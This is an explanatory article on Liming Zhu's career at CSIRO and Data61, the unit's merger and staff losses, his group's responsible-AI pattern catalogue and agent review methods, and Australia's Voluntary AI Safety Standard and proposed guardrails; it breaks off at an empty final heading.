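# Liming Zhu and responsible AI research at Australia's CSIRO and Data61

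## Liming Zhu's posts and the rise and merger of Data61

Liming Zhu is a software engineering researcher and Research Director at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. He headed Data61, CSIRO's digital and AI research unit, from November 2025 until sometime in 2026. CSIRO has since combined Data61 with its manufacturing unit. Zhu is also a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), an academic title for people whose main employer is elsewhere.

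Zhu's recent work is mostly on responsible AI, the practice of building and running AI systems so that they meet stated principles such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. His group wrote a catalogue of engineering patterns for responsible AI, CSIRO contributed to the Australian Government's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard, and Zhu sits on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. Separating his contributions from his employer's requires knowing which posts he held and when, and how the organisation was restructured over that time.

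### CSIRO, Data61 and the National AI Centre

CSIRO is about a century old and works across most of the sciences, from farming and energy to radio astronomy. It receives close to a billion dollars a year in federal funding (all sums here are in Australian dollars).

Data61 grew out of a funding cut to National ICT Australia (NICTA), which had been a national research centre for computing since 2002. In May 2014 the Abbott government announced that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016, according to a history by the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's staff union. Long takeover talks with CSIRO followed. A proposal to merge NICTA with CSIRO's Digital Productivity Flagship came out in April 2015, and the two organisations confirmed the merger in late August. The technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner led the new entity, called Data61. CSIRO spent about a year absorbing it, which is probably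 why some accounts date Data61 to 2015 and others to 2016.

Turner stepped down in 2019, and in May 2020 CSIRO appointed Jon Whittle, then dean of information technology at Monash University, to succeed him. Whittle's role was smaller than Turner's. He was a director, like the heads of CSIRO's other units, rather than a chief executive, and he had no seat on the agency's Executive Team. InnovationAus' *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus* took this as a sign that CSIRO was putting less weight on data science as a commercial field. Zhu later took over Whittle's post.

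The National AI Centre, which promotes responsible use of AI by Australian organisations, also began inside CSIRO, in 2021. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported that the May 2024 federal budget set aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and an advisory board, both within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which runs national AI policy. The centre moved there on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*, and iTnews reported that its next head came from Microsoft rather than CSIRO. Guidance the centre has issued since the move is therefore the department's, even where CSIRO researchers helped to write it.

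### Zhu's posts

Zhu's CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Liming Zhu*, has the fullest list of his posts. It gives years but no months, and several posts overlap.

| Years | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | Various roles, including research group leader | NICTA |
| 2015–2025 | Research Director, Software and Computational Systems | Data61 |
| 2016–2024 | Chair, committee on blockchain and distributed ledger technologies | Standards Australia |
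| 2020–2021 | Director, Engineering and Design | Data61 |
| 2022–2023 | Lead, Critical Infrastructure Protection and Resilience Mission | CSIRO |
| 2025–2026 | Research Unit Director | Data61 |

Two of Zhu's titles are easy to confuse. He spent a decade as Research Director, running one large programme inside Data61, and well under a year as Research Unit Director, running the whole unit.

Zhu was at NICTA before he finished his doctorate, which UNSW awarded in 2007, and he moved into Data61 in the year of the merger. He came to AI fairly late, after working on software architecture, including a reference design for exchanging data between Australian lenders, and then on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. He chaired the national standards committee on blockchain for eight years, and "The Blockchain as a Software Connector", a 2016 paper he wrote with six colleagues,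 won a Most Influential Paper award in 2026. His CSIRO profile also lists among his impact stories "leadership in establishing" the standards body for the Consumer Data Right, the scheme under which Australians can have a bank or energy company pass their data to a competitor. The profile does not separate his part in that work from his colleagues'.

The profile gives him four current roles:

- Research Director at CSIRO, covering AI engineering, responsible and safe AI, privacy, cybersecurity and digital resilience
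- member of the leadership team of the Responsible AI Research Centre
- Australia's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report
- conjoint full professor at UNSW

### The Responsible AI Research Centre

The Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide is a joint venture between CSIRO and the University of Adelaide (now Adelaide University), with the South Australian Government as the third partner. It opened on 9 December 2024, as CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* (2024) announced. The university pledged $10 million of the $20 million in funding, and CSIRO and the state pledged $5 million each, according to InDaily's *Australian research centre launched to tackle responsible AI* (2024).

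The centre is meant to combine CSIRO's expertise in software engineering for AI with the expertise of the university's Australian Institute for Machine Learning in the models themselves. The launch announcement, University of Adelaide's *Responsible AI focus for new research centre* (2024), set out four themes. One was tracing AI-generated content back to trusted sources of data, to counter misinformation. Another was the science of how AI interacts with the physical world, for instance in robots. The other two were systems that can judge the limits of their own knowledge and express uncertainty reliably, and systems that understand cause and effect and can therefore explain what they do.

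The third of these has since moved closer to Zhu's field. At the launch it was called "Diverse AI" and was meant to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make while sounding confident. Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* now describes it as evaluating the safety of AI systems, including ways to make a system ask for more data or human help when it does not know enough. Qinghua Lu, one of its two leaders, heads a CSIRO team on software engineering for AI and has written two books with Zhu.

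The centre's director is Javen Qinfeng Shi, a specialist in causal AI, who took over from an interim director, Simon Lucey. Adelaide University's *Team* page lists Zhu in the centre's six-person leadership group, alongside Shi, Lucey, a state official, a university pro vice-chancellor and another CSIRO scientist.

### Zhu's months in charge of Data61

Data61 was already shrinking when Zhu took charge. According to the CSIRO Staff Association, the unit's leaders told staff in March 2024 that a funding shortfall might mean an operating reduction of up to 20 per cent, and executives then denied for months that they planned to cut jobs. CSIRO as a whole was also short of money. A one-off pandemic grant of $454 million had run out in 2023–24, and in August 2024 the chief executive, Doug Hilton, announced that CSIRO would cut between 375 and 500 support jobs as part of an effort to save $100 million,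 according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

Aaron Quigley, Data61's deputy director, left for the Australian National University in October 2025. The following month, staff learned by email that Whittle and Marcus Zipper, the head of the manufacturing unit, would leave their roles on Friday 14 November. Katja Digweed would become acting director of Manufacturing and Zhu acting director of Data61. Neither departing director replied to Information Age, which had seen the email, and CSIRO publicly thanked them without giving a reason for their departures.

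The same email credited Whittle with having "led the creation" of the National AI Centre and built "Australia's largest Responsible AI team", which had helped to shape government guidance on AI. Farewell emails tend to be generous, but this one is CSIRO management's own account of who built the team in which Zhu did his best-known work.

CSIRO began "early engagement" with staff about a merger in late November, within about two weeks of Zhu's appointment. Formal consultation followed in March 2026. In April CSIRO told staff it had decided to combine Data61 with Manufacturing in a new research unit, Technology, according to a 30 April InnovationAus report that the CSIRO Staff Association reprinted. So Zhu spent nearly all of his time as head running a unit that might not stay separate. He had little chance to set its direction, and nothing CSIRO has published describes a strategy of his.

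### The staff losses

The union counts about 120 departures from Data61 since July 2024. It told a Senate inquiry that this was roughly 20 per cent of the unit's workforce, according to *Chapter 3* of an Australian Senate report on the challenges facing CSIRO. If both figures are right, Data61 had around 600 people before the losses began.

The CSIRO Staff Association obtained a breakdown from CSIRO's executives after it invoked its consultation rights and the dispute procedures in the staff agreement:

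| How they left | Number |
|---|---|
| Resigned | 59 |
| Fixed term ended without renewal | 42 |
| Casual staff let go | 10 |
| Retired | 7 |
| Total of the listed categories | 118 |

The categories add up to 118, not 120, and the union does not explain the gap. It calls the losses "shadow cuts". The phrase fits the 42 unrenewed contracts and the 10 casual jobs reasonably well, but the other 66 people resigned or retired. Some of them may have left because they expected cuts, though the figures don't show how many. Of the 59 who resigned, 34 were on fixed-term contracts in a unit that was letting such contracts lapse.

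Early-career researchers were the largest group lost, with 28 people, followed by 14 research scientists and 13 engineers. The Pullenvale site in Queensland lost 28 people, Eveleigh in Sydney lost 21 and Clayton in Melbourne lost 20.

According to the union, CSIRO admitted in November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing, that 120 jobs had been lost. In April 2026 a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm that number to InnovationAus. The figure is therefore best attributed to the union, which says the data behind it came from CSIRO.

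### Why CSIRO merged the units

CSIRO justified the merger as a way to improve coordination. In its proposal to staff, which the union quotes, it argued that Data61 and Manufacturing both had difficulty doing their own research while also supporting applied work across the rest of CSIRO and in several industries. It said a single unit could plan its targets together and would give outside partners and government one point of contact. In a May newsletter for Data61's research students, CSIRO (2026) said the merger was one of a series of "strategic science shifts", that a review had identified the opportunity, and that the Data61 branding would change over gradually.

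The union saw the merger as the end of "the Data61 experiment", after two years in which the unit had lost a fifth of its people. CSIRO did not mention money in its stated reasons, while the union complained mostly about money and about how little the executives would disclose. Both accounts could be right, because a merger can improve coordination and also help an agency that needs to spend less. The internal papers might show which mattered more. CSIRO released documents on the decision on 3 July 2026 in response to a freedom-of-information request, but it supplies them only on application and with exemptions.

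The union got some support on disclosure from a Senate committee in April 2026. The committee's report, Parliament of Australia's *Funding and Resourcing for the CSIRO* (2026), recommended that CSIRO keep engaging with staff who felt there had been too little consultation over job losses, and that the government clarify whether more cuts were coming. InnovationAus noted that the committee did not recommend more funding. The government has nonetheless committed a further $387.4 million to CSIRO over four years, on top of $278 million announced in 2025, as MQ World reported.

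### Who leads Technology, and when Zhu's term ended

No public source names the director of the Technology unit. CSIRO's *Chief Executive and Executive Team* lists Rob Hough one level above, as executive director for Technology, National Facilities and Collections, a sector that also includes the Pawsey supercomputing centre, the marine research fleet and the national radio telescopes. CSIRO advertised that executive director post on 2 July 2026, with applications closing on 31 July, in *Executive Director Technology, National Facilities and Collections* (2026).

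No source gives the day on which Zhu stopped being head of Data61, and his profile has only the year. The union expected the new unit to start in May 2026, and the unit labels on CSIRO's website roughly agree. A news release of 15 May from CSIRO (2026) is still labelled Data61, while CSIRO's *Good sense* (2026), an article of 24 June on quantum sensors, is labelled Technology. This is weak evidence, because web labels can lag behind a reorganisation. A firmer limit comes from an article Zhu wrote on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. CSIRO's *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026) appeared on 17 August, and its photo caption calls him "CSIRO Research Director". His time as head most likely ended between May and mid-August, after six to nine months.

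It is also unclear whether he ever held the post permanently. Information Age called him acting director in November 2025. The profile lists him as Research Unit Director for 2025–2026, without "acting", but may have omitted the word. No announcement of a permanent appointment has been found.

Many speaker biographies still describe Zhu as the leader of Data61, as does Adelaide University's list of the Responsible AI Research Centre's leaders. This was accurate for part of 2025 and 2026, and organisers tend to copy biographies from one event to the next. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) uses the current description in its speaker biography, "Research Director at CSIRO and former Head of Data61".

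## Engineering methods for responsible AI from Zhu's research group

Zhu's group at Data61 began with a practical complaint that AI ethics principles were too abstract for developers to apply. By 2022 governments, companies and other organisations had issued nearly 100 sets of AI principles and guidelines, which largely agreed with one another. Australia's set has eight principles, including fairness, accountability and "human-centred values", but a developer who wants to respect human-centred values still does not know what to build. Lu, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) that without more concrete guidance, practitioners have "nothing much beyond truisms".

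Researchers had already turned some principles into algorithms, mostly those that can be expressed mathematically, such as fairness and privacy. Zhu's group reviewed tools of this kind from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon and found that most worked only on the model. Few dealt with accountability or contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). Yet a company can do harm even with a good model, for instance if it feeds the model outdated data or keeps no record of which version made a decision.

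Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, argued that these problems span the whole engineering life cycle and all the components of a system. Zhu (2023) made the same argument to software engineers in *Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI*, a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Melbourne. On this view, engineers have to put principles into practice across the whole system, from the first requirements to monitoring after release, because work on the model alone is not enough.

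Zhu is the keynote's sole author, but the research behind it was joint. Qinghua Lu is the first author of the roadmap, the catalogue and most of the papers that followed. Lu led Data61's Responsible AI science team, according to SIGGRAPH Asia's *Qinghua Lu*, a 2023 conference biography. Zhu is the second author of the roadmap and the catalogue. Xiwei Xu and Jon Whittle, then head of Data61, also worked on both. Zhenchang Xing worked on the roadmap, and Didar Zowghi and Aurelie Jacquet worked on the catalogue. Author order suggests that Lu did most of the work on these papers, though it cannot show whose idea the approach was.

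### How the group built the pattern catalogue

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem, written up with its context, benefits and drawbacks. Knowing the drawbacks lets a team choose between patterns instead of adopting every item on a checklist. In an opinion article for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, Zhu told businesses that responsible AI was neither "a box-ticking exercise" nor a one-off initiative.

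The six authors collected their patterns through a multivocal literature review, which covers practitioners' documents as well as academic papers. They searched five academic databases and the first ten pages of Google results, up to 31 July 2022. They excluded anything that discussed only principles or only algorithms, and followed up references from highly cited papers. The final set had 205 academic items and 69 from practitioners. The practitioner count understates the material because the authors grouped it by company, so the 13 relevant tools on Microsoft's website counted as one item.

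They then looked for solutions they could generalise. For example, several papers described protecting privacy by training a model across many devices without pooling the data, so they made "federated learner" a pattern. By early 2023 the catalogue held 63 patterns, as Lu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023).

| Group | Patterns | What they cover | Examples |
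|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Rules and oversight, at the level of an industry, an organisation or a team | Regulatory sandbox, ethics committee, diverse team |
| Process | 17 | Steps in development, from requirements to operation | AI suitability assessment, ethical acceptance testing |
| Product | 22 | Features of the system itself | AI mode switcher, ethical black box |

Some of these practices are more demanding than their names suggest. In an AI suitability assessment, the team first asks whether the product needs AI, since a simple rule may be cheaper and more predictable. Under "verifiable ethical requirement", the team must revise or remove any requirement that nobody can check. This is good engineering discipline, but it is hard to apply to some of the principles the project started from. The researchers concede that some, such as human-centred values, are hard to validate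 with numbers.

Several patterns are much older than AI ethics. Failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and rank the risks, goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. Fault tree analysis, which traces how small failures combine into large ones, came from Bell Laboratories in 1962. Other patterns have less of a track record. The catalogue includes an "incentive registry" that records rewards for an AI system's ethical behaviour, and one of its two known uses is a scheme for rewarding academics who practise open science. A known use shows only that someone has built something similar, whether or not it worked.

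Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu turned the catalogue into a book, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, which Addison-Wesley published in 2023. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, has since grown to include patterns for interaction between people and AI. It also maps the collection to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

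### One pattern applied to a hiring tool

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* describes one of the simpler product patterns. AI systems should support human autonomy, so the pattern lets users turn the AI component on and off efficiently. The switch works like a kill switch for the AI component and leaves the rest of the system running. Designers can also add human approval of critical decisions, a fallback that undoes a decision, a guard that limits the conditions in which the AI can run, and a channel for complaints.

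CSIRO's three known uses of the pattern are all in vehicles: Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars and a Baidu minibus. A tool that screens job applicants is a harder case. Suppose it ranks 2,000 applications and rejects the bottom half. With the pattern, a recruiter could switch off the ranking and read the applications in the order they arrived. A person would approve each batch of rejections before the tool sent them, and the fallback would return wrongly rejected people to the pool. The guard would stop the tool from ranking applicants for any kind of job the company had not tested it on.

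CSIRO lists two benefits of letting users switch the AI off: they trust the system more, and they can override its decisions. It also lists two drawbacks. Frequent switching can disrupt a system that has to respond in near real time, though this hardly matters in hiring. Performance also depends on everything else once the AI is off, which matters a great deal here. A few recruiters would have to read 2,000 applications without it, so they will probably leave it on.

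The mode switcher pattern gives the switch and the complaints channel to users and operators. Its list of affected people omits those the system makes decisions about, such as job applicants in the hiring case. The wider catalogue includes them as "AI impacted subjects", with loan applicants as an example. A company that followed only the mode switcher page could implement the pattern in full and still give rejected applicants no way to object.

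The switch also doesn't help a recruiter who cannot tell when to use it. Bias in a ranking tool usually shows up in the totals rather than in any single decision. To detect it, the team would need a second pattern, CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, which monitors a running system's outcomes against set requirements and sends an alert when a preset condition is met. It could, for example, compare the shares of men and women who reach an interview each week. CSIRO lists as a drawback that some risks are hard to quantify. Even when they are easy to quantify, the company still has to decide how large a gap to accept.

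### From bank chatbots to foundation models

The group's first detailed case study was of chatbots for banks. Lu and Zhu wrote it with Whittle and three colleagues from Data61 and industry, including Yuxiu Luo of the bank Westpac and Mingjian Tang of the software company Atlassian. They divided the development of a chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant platform into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and listed the tasks, risks and suitable patterns for each. One risk at the design stage is that experts from similar backgrounds write all the sample questions, and the matching pattern is "diverse team". They also identified two patterns that the catalogue lacked, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation (a standard way of testing a model on data held back from its training).

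Lu and colleagues concluded that the case study demonstrated the catalogue's usefulness. It shows that the patterns cover the risks they identified, but it reports no change in how any chatbot treated customers. The Watson chatbot, whose answers staff wrote in advance, was also about to be overtaken by ChatGPT, which composed its own.

*A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers newer systems built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A reference architecture is a template that shows which components a system needs and how they fit together. This one has three layers: the supply chain layer covers where models, data and other components come from, the system layer is the product itself, and the operation layer monitors the product while it runs.

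The paper describes seven design decisions and the trade-offs in each. A company can train its own model, which gives it control over the data but costs far more than buying access to someone else's. It can have a person or a second model verify answers before users see them, which also costs more. It can show users the system's intermediate steps, which builds trust but may reveal private or commercially sensitive information. Technical guardrails (filters and checks around the model) operate on the user's prompt, the intermediate steps, and the final answer.

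The paper also forecasts that foundation models will first connect many smaller programs and then, within about ten years, take over most of their functions. The forecast covers most components in all three layers, and the paper advises developers to split software into small parts that are easy to remove. That should keep a system maintainable, but it may not keep it safe, because a verifier that has become part of the model is no longer an independent check on it. In one version of the forecast, though, continuous risk assessment stays outside the model.

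The authors evaluated the architecture by mapping it to one system, a GPT-4 chatbot from their own project that helps scientists assess the risks of their AI work. The chatbot draws on the pattern catalogue and the group's companion tool. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes that tool, which turns ethical principles into questions for a risk assessment. The authors found that the chatbot fitted the architecture, which they called "complete and usable". A fit was likely, however, because the same project had built the chatbot around the same patterns. The paper won *IEEE Software*'s award for the best paper of its year, according to CSIRO.

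### A framework for investors

Investors can put pressure on companies in ways that the companies' own developers cannot. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for investors who weigh environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Sung Une Lee is the first of its eight authors. Zhu is another, as are Jessica Cairns and Moana Nottage, who were at the fund manager Alphinity.

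The framework has three components and draws on engagements with 28 companies. An investor can use it to judge how much a company's use of AI matters for its environmental and social impact, question the company about its commitment to responsible AI, and examine particular areas of risk. Because the 28 companies shaped the framework, they cannot provide an independent test of it. Investors would presumably like to know whether companies that score well later have fewer AI failures, but finding out would take years of follow-up.

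### Methods for AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal from a user, breaks it into steps and carries them out, often with outside tools. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2023), Lu, Zhu and colleagues proposed a reference architecture for agents and evaluated it by mapping it to two real-world examples. Yue Liu and seven colleagues, including Lu and Zhu, described 18 patterns, with their trade-offs and known uses, in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024). In some patterns, an agent asks a person or another agent to comment on its plan. In another, several agents vote, and the system logs each agent's identity and actions so that people can trace responsibility.

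The group next developed a way to review an agent's design. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, a procedure from 2000 in which reviewers check a software design against concrete scenarios. Rick Kazman of the University of Hawaii, who helped create the original method, was a co-author. A November 2026 survey, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, lists AgentArcEval as a 2026 publication.

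The researchers argue that the older methods fall short for agents. Conventional reviewers assume that engineers have fixed a system's requirements and structure in advance, but an agent works out its own sub-tasks and may assemble different tools for every query. It also makes some trade-offs itself, such as between cost and convenience, and can keep changing after the review. The researchers therefore want reviewers to concentrate on technical guardrails, such as spending caps and fallback behaviours, and to repeat the review periodically. They searched the literature up to 2 January 2025, narrowed 1,080 results to 119 studies, and found no existing method that suited agents without changes. They also wrote general scenarios for eleven qualities, including safety, privacy and contestability.

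Their only case study was Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals. Two co-authors, Angela Shi and Tristan Tan, work for Luna's maker, Empathetic AI. The reviewers took relevant guardrails from the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, chose seven of the eleven qualities and set a target for each. For example, Luna should be at least 95 per cent accurate, and experts should resolve every contested recommendation within 48 hours.

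The review found that Luna had no means of learning from corrections and no proper monitoring, and that its privacy filter covered only what the user typed. The reviewers decided to add a memory, logging for every component, and guardrails throughout the system. A good design review should produce changes like these, but the paper has no measurements of Luna before and after, so readers can't tell whether the new design met the targets. Lu and colleagues say they are applying the method to more agents and will report comparative results.

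### Whether the patterns make systems safer

The group has not yet shown that its methods improve the systems built with them. The chatbot study, the foundation-model architecture and AgentArcEval all test whether a method fits a real system, but none compares systems built with and without the method. Even the weaker claim that practitioners find the patterns useful has little support, because the practitioners in these case studies were mostly co-authors or worked on the product under review.

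In 2022 Lu and colleagues wrote that they still planned to validate the catalogue's "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects. They discussed the limits of their literature review at length, noting that people define responsible AI loosely and that a search can miss relevant work. To reduce these problems, they used broad search terms, consulted reference lists, and had a second researcher check a random sample of the first one's selections. These precautions make it likely that the catalogue reflects what organisations were doing in 2022, but they don't show whether those organisations were doing the right things. Researchers could help answer that with a modest experiment in which several teams review the same flawed design, half of them using the catalogue, and the researchers count the flaws each team finds.

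The AgentArcEval paper lists three limits. Its authors worked from a small number of projects, drew the scenarios partly from their own experience, and expect the field to change quickly. They plan to publish the method as a living document that others can amend. To reduce bias, they checked their list of qualities against standard books on software architecture and responsible AI. However, each of the three books they cite has at least one of them as an author, so the check was not fully independent.

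The original patterns may also suit agents poorly, since the search for patterns ended four months before ChatGPT's release. The record-keeping patterns have transferred well, and the foundation-model architecture reuses the bill of materials, the version registry and the black box. Patterns that rely on a person stepping in transfer less easily. Switching off an agent stops its next action, but the fallback cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. The mode switcher also depends on the AI component staying off.

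Agents also pose a problem for Zhu's broader claim. AgentArcEval attributes an agent's autonomy to the foundation model's "opaque internals". If so, engineers who work around the model can limit what an agent does, but they will struggle to find out why it chose a harmful step or to remove its tendency to choose such steps. The group's answer amounts to containing the agent with spending caps, monitoring, human fallback and repeated review. That suits a company like Luna's maker, which built its product on GPT-4o and has little say in how OpenAI trains its models.

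## CSIRO's part in Australia's AI safety standard and guardrails proposals

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard is the Australian Government's 2024 guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Zhu's group drew on it in its Luna review. The standard credits Data61 as an organisation, and the evidence that Zhu contributed personally comes from his CSIRO profile. Alongside the standard, the government proposed making almost the same requirements compulsory in high-risk settings, but it never made the proposal law.

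### From ethics principles to proposed law

Australia had relied on its voluntary AI ethics principles since 2019. In 2023 the government asked the public whether they were enough, and respondents overwhelmingly said they were not, at least in high-risk settings. The government responded in January 2024 by committing to work with industry on a voluntary standard and to consider mandatory "guardrails". In Australian policy, a guardrail is a requirement on an organisation, not a technical filter on a model.

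The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) has August on its cover, but the department's web page dates its publication to 5 September 2024. Consultation on the mandatory version opened the same day with the department's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It closed on 4 October, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

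On 21 October 2025 the department published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condenses the standard's ten guardrails into six practices. The National AI Plan, released in December 2025, did not take up the ten mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws.

### The ten guardrails and a hiring tool

The standard includes four worked examples: a chatbot, a facial recognition system, a hotel recommendation engine and a camera system that detects hazards in a warehouse. None of them is about hiring, so the table returns to the tool that ranks 2,000 job applications and rejects the bottom half. It applies the detailed text of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* to an employer that buys the tool. That employer is a "deployer", an organisation that supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service.

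| Guardrail | What the employer would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Make a senior person answerable for the tool and train the staff who use it |
| 2. Risk management | Assess how the tool could harm applicants, and reassess when the tool or its use changes |
| 3. Data governance and security | Find out what data the developer used, and protect applicants' personal information |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Set measurable pass marks, test the tool before using it, and keep checking it |
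| 5. Human oversight | Give a competent person the authority to intervene |
| 6. Disclosure | Tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision |
| 7. Contestability | Let applicants challenge the outcome, and put someone in charge of their complaints |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Get the tool's known limits and biases from the supplier, and report problems back |
| 9. Records | Keep an inventory of AI systems, with their risks and test results |
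| 10. Stakeholder engagement | Consult the people affected, look for unwanted bias, and make the tool accessible |

Guardrail 4 probably involves the most work. The employer has to link each potential harm to a measurable criterion, set a threshold, and write down why that threshold is adequate. For example, it might require that women reach an interview at no less than 90 per cent of the rate for men. It would then test the tool on representative applications that the developer had not used in training. The person accountable for the tool would have to approve its release.

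The standard leaves the choice of threshold to the employer. In the warehouse example, a fictional manufacturer requires its cameras to catch more than 90 per cent of hazards and its voice recognition to be at least 90 per cent accurate across accents, but the example doesn't explain either figure. It shows more clearly why testing matters. The system raises too many false alarms because the lighting and camera angles in the pilot plant differ from those in its training data, and the voice recognition works poorly for some workers from multicultural backgrounds. A hiring tool trained on another company's past recruits could fail similarly.

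Guardrail 7 gives rejected applicants a way to complain, which CSIRO's mode switcher pattern lacked. They can use it only if they know AI was involved, so guardrail 7 depends on guardrail 6. The standard also treats over-reliance by users as a key risk, which may change as people get used to a system.

Guardrail 8 is harder for an employer to carry out alone, because the employer can't inspect a model that someone else built, and under a voluntary standard the supplier has no duty to explain it. The department advises writing the necessary duties into the contract. A large bank can probably insist on that, but a small firm buying from a big overseas supplier may have to accept the supplier's terms.

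### What the mandatory version would have changed

The first nine guardrails were nearly identical in the voluntary and mandatory versions. The tenth voluntary guardrail is about consulting stakeholders, whereas the tenth mandatory one would have required a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the other guardrails before it goes on the market. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could have carried out the assessment. The hiring tool's developer would have needed a certificate before selling it, and an employer that later retrained the tool on its own past hires might have needed a new one.

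The voluntary standard covers every organisation and every use of AI, though its first version focuses on deployers. The mandatory guardrails would have applied only to developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and the department proposed two ways for a system to count as high-risk.

One way an AI system could count as high-risk under the proposed guardrails was through its intended or foreseeable use. Organisations would have considered the risk to people's human rights, physical or mental health and safety, and legal position. They would also have considered harm to groups, including cultural groups' collective rights, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. They would then have judged how severe and widespread those harms might be.

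In the department's examples, an automated CV scanner that decides whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can affect access to work and discriminate against particular groups. The proposals paper cites Amazon, which abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. A rostering system might also qualify, for instance if it ignored employees' caring duties, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

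The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, and both lists included recruitment. The department worried that a list would catch harmless uses, and thought principles would adapt better as the technology changed. But principles leave a company to judge whether its own product is dangerous enough to regulate. The think tank Per Capita asked for a specific list in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

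The other way for AI to qualify as high-risk was to be a general-purpose model, which people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. The department proposed to cover all such models, reasoning that nobody can foresee all their uses. This category is very broad, and the department asked whether a threshold of computing power or the advice of a scientific panel would be a better test. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations but raised concerns about how the proposal paper defined high-risk AI, beginning with its account of general-purpose models.

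### What CSIRO and Zhu contributed

The best evidence of CSIRO's role is in the standard's acknowledgements, which thank Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute, all partners of the National AI Centre, for contributing "extensive knowledge, experience and expertise" to its creation. Other organisations receive thanks for guiding the consultation or reviewing a draft, so Data61 seems to have been among the main contributors. The centre had left CSIRO only two months before publication, so it probably did much of the drafting while still part of CSIRO.

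The acknowledgements do not name Zhu, but this is weak evidence about his role because they list mostly organisations and only one individual, a reviewer called Kendra Vant. His CSIRO profile includes the standard among the initiatives he contributed to, without describing what he did. The claim is plausible because he was a research director at Data61 at the time. An OECD biography, *Liming Zhu*, also lists him as a member of the centre's Responsible AI at Scale think tank, whose guidance is acknowledged in the standard. He could have contributed through Data61, the think tank, or both.

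None of the standard's 94 references is to the pattern catalogue or any other publication by Zhu's group. Most are to the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Data61's researchers may well have shaped the text in meetings and drafts, and government guidance often borrows ideas without citing them. But the documented influence is that of the standard on the group, as in the Luna review.

CSIRO's clearest link to the mandatory guardrails proposals is Bronwyn Fox, then its chief scientist. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists her among the 12 experts whom the industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed to advise on the proposals. Zhu was not a member, but other members had ties to him or his colleagues: Aurelie Jacquet co-wrote the pattern catalogue, Simon Lucey later joined him in the leadership of the Responsible AI Research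 Centre, and Toby Walsh had held leading roles at Data61 and UNSW. The department developed the proposed guardrails in consultation with the group, which first met on 2 February 2024 and had a term ending on 30 June. It is unclear whether CSIRO also made a submission to the public consultation.

According to his profile, Zhu also contributed to government guidance on AI assurance (checking that a system meets its requirements) and to separate guidance on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content. Both claims rest on the profile alone, which gives no title, date or role for either. The watermarking and labelling guidance overlaps with guardrail 6. The mandatory version of that guardrail would have required companies only to make their "best efforts" to ensure that people could detect AI-generated content, because even the best watermarking techniques had technical drawbacks.

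### His work with standards bodies and the OECD

The evidence for Zhu's work on international AI standards also comes from biographies. His CSIRO profile mentions contributions to "ISO AI standards", and his OECD biography says he contributes to an AI trustworthiness committee at Standards Australia, the national standards body. The OECD biography is undated but seems to be from 2023, since it mentions his keynote that year and describes his responsible AI book as forthcoming.

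Neither biography names the ISO standards Zhu worked on. If he helped write ISO/IEC 42001, he influenced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard through its most cited source as well as through Data61. Zhu did not lead Australia's AI standards work; Jacquet chaired the national AI standards committee in early 2024.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI policy website called OECD.AI. Zhu's profile mentions "OECD.AI work on risks and accountability", and the site includes his biography, which suggests some association with it. Neither page identifies a working group, an appointment or an OECD report that he helped write.

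### The argument over binding rules

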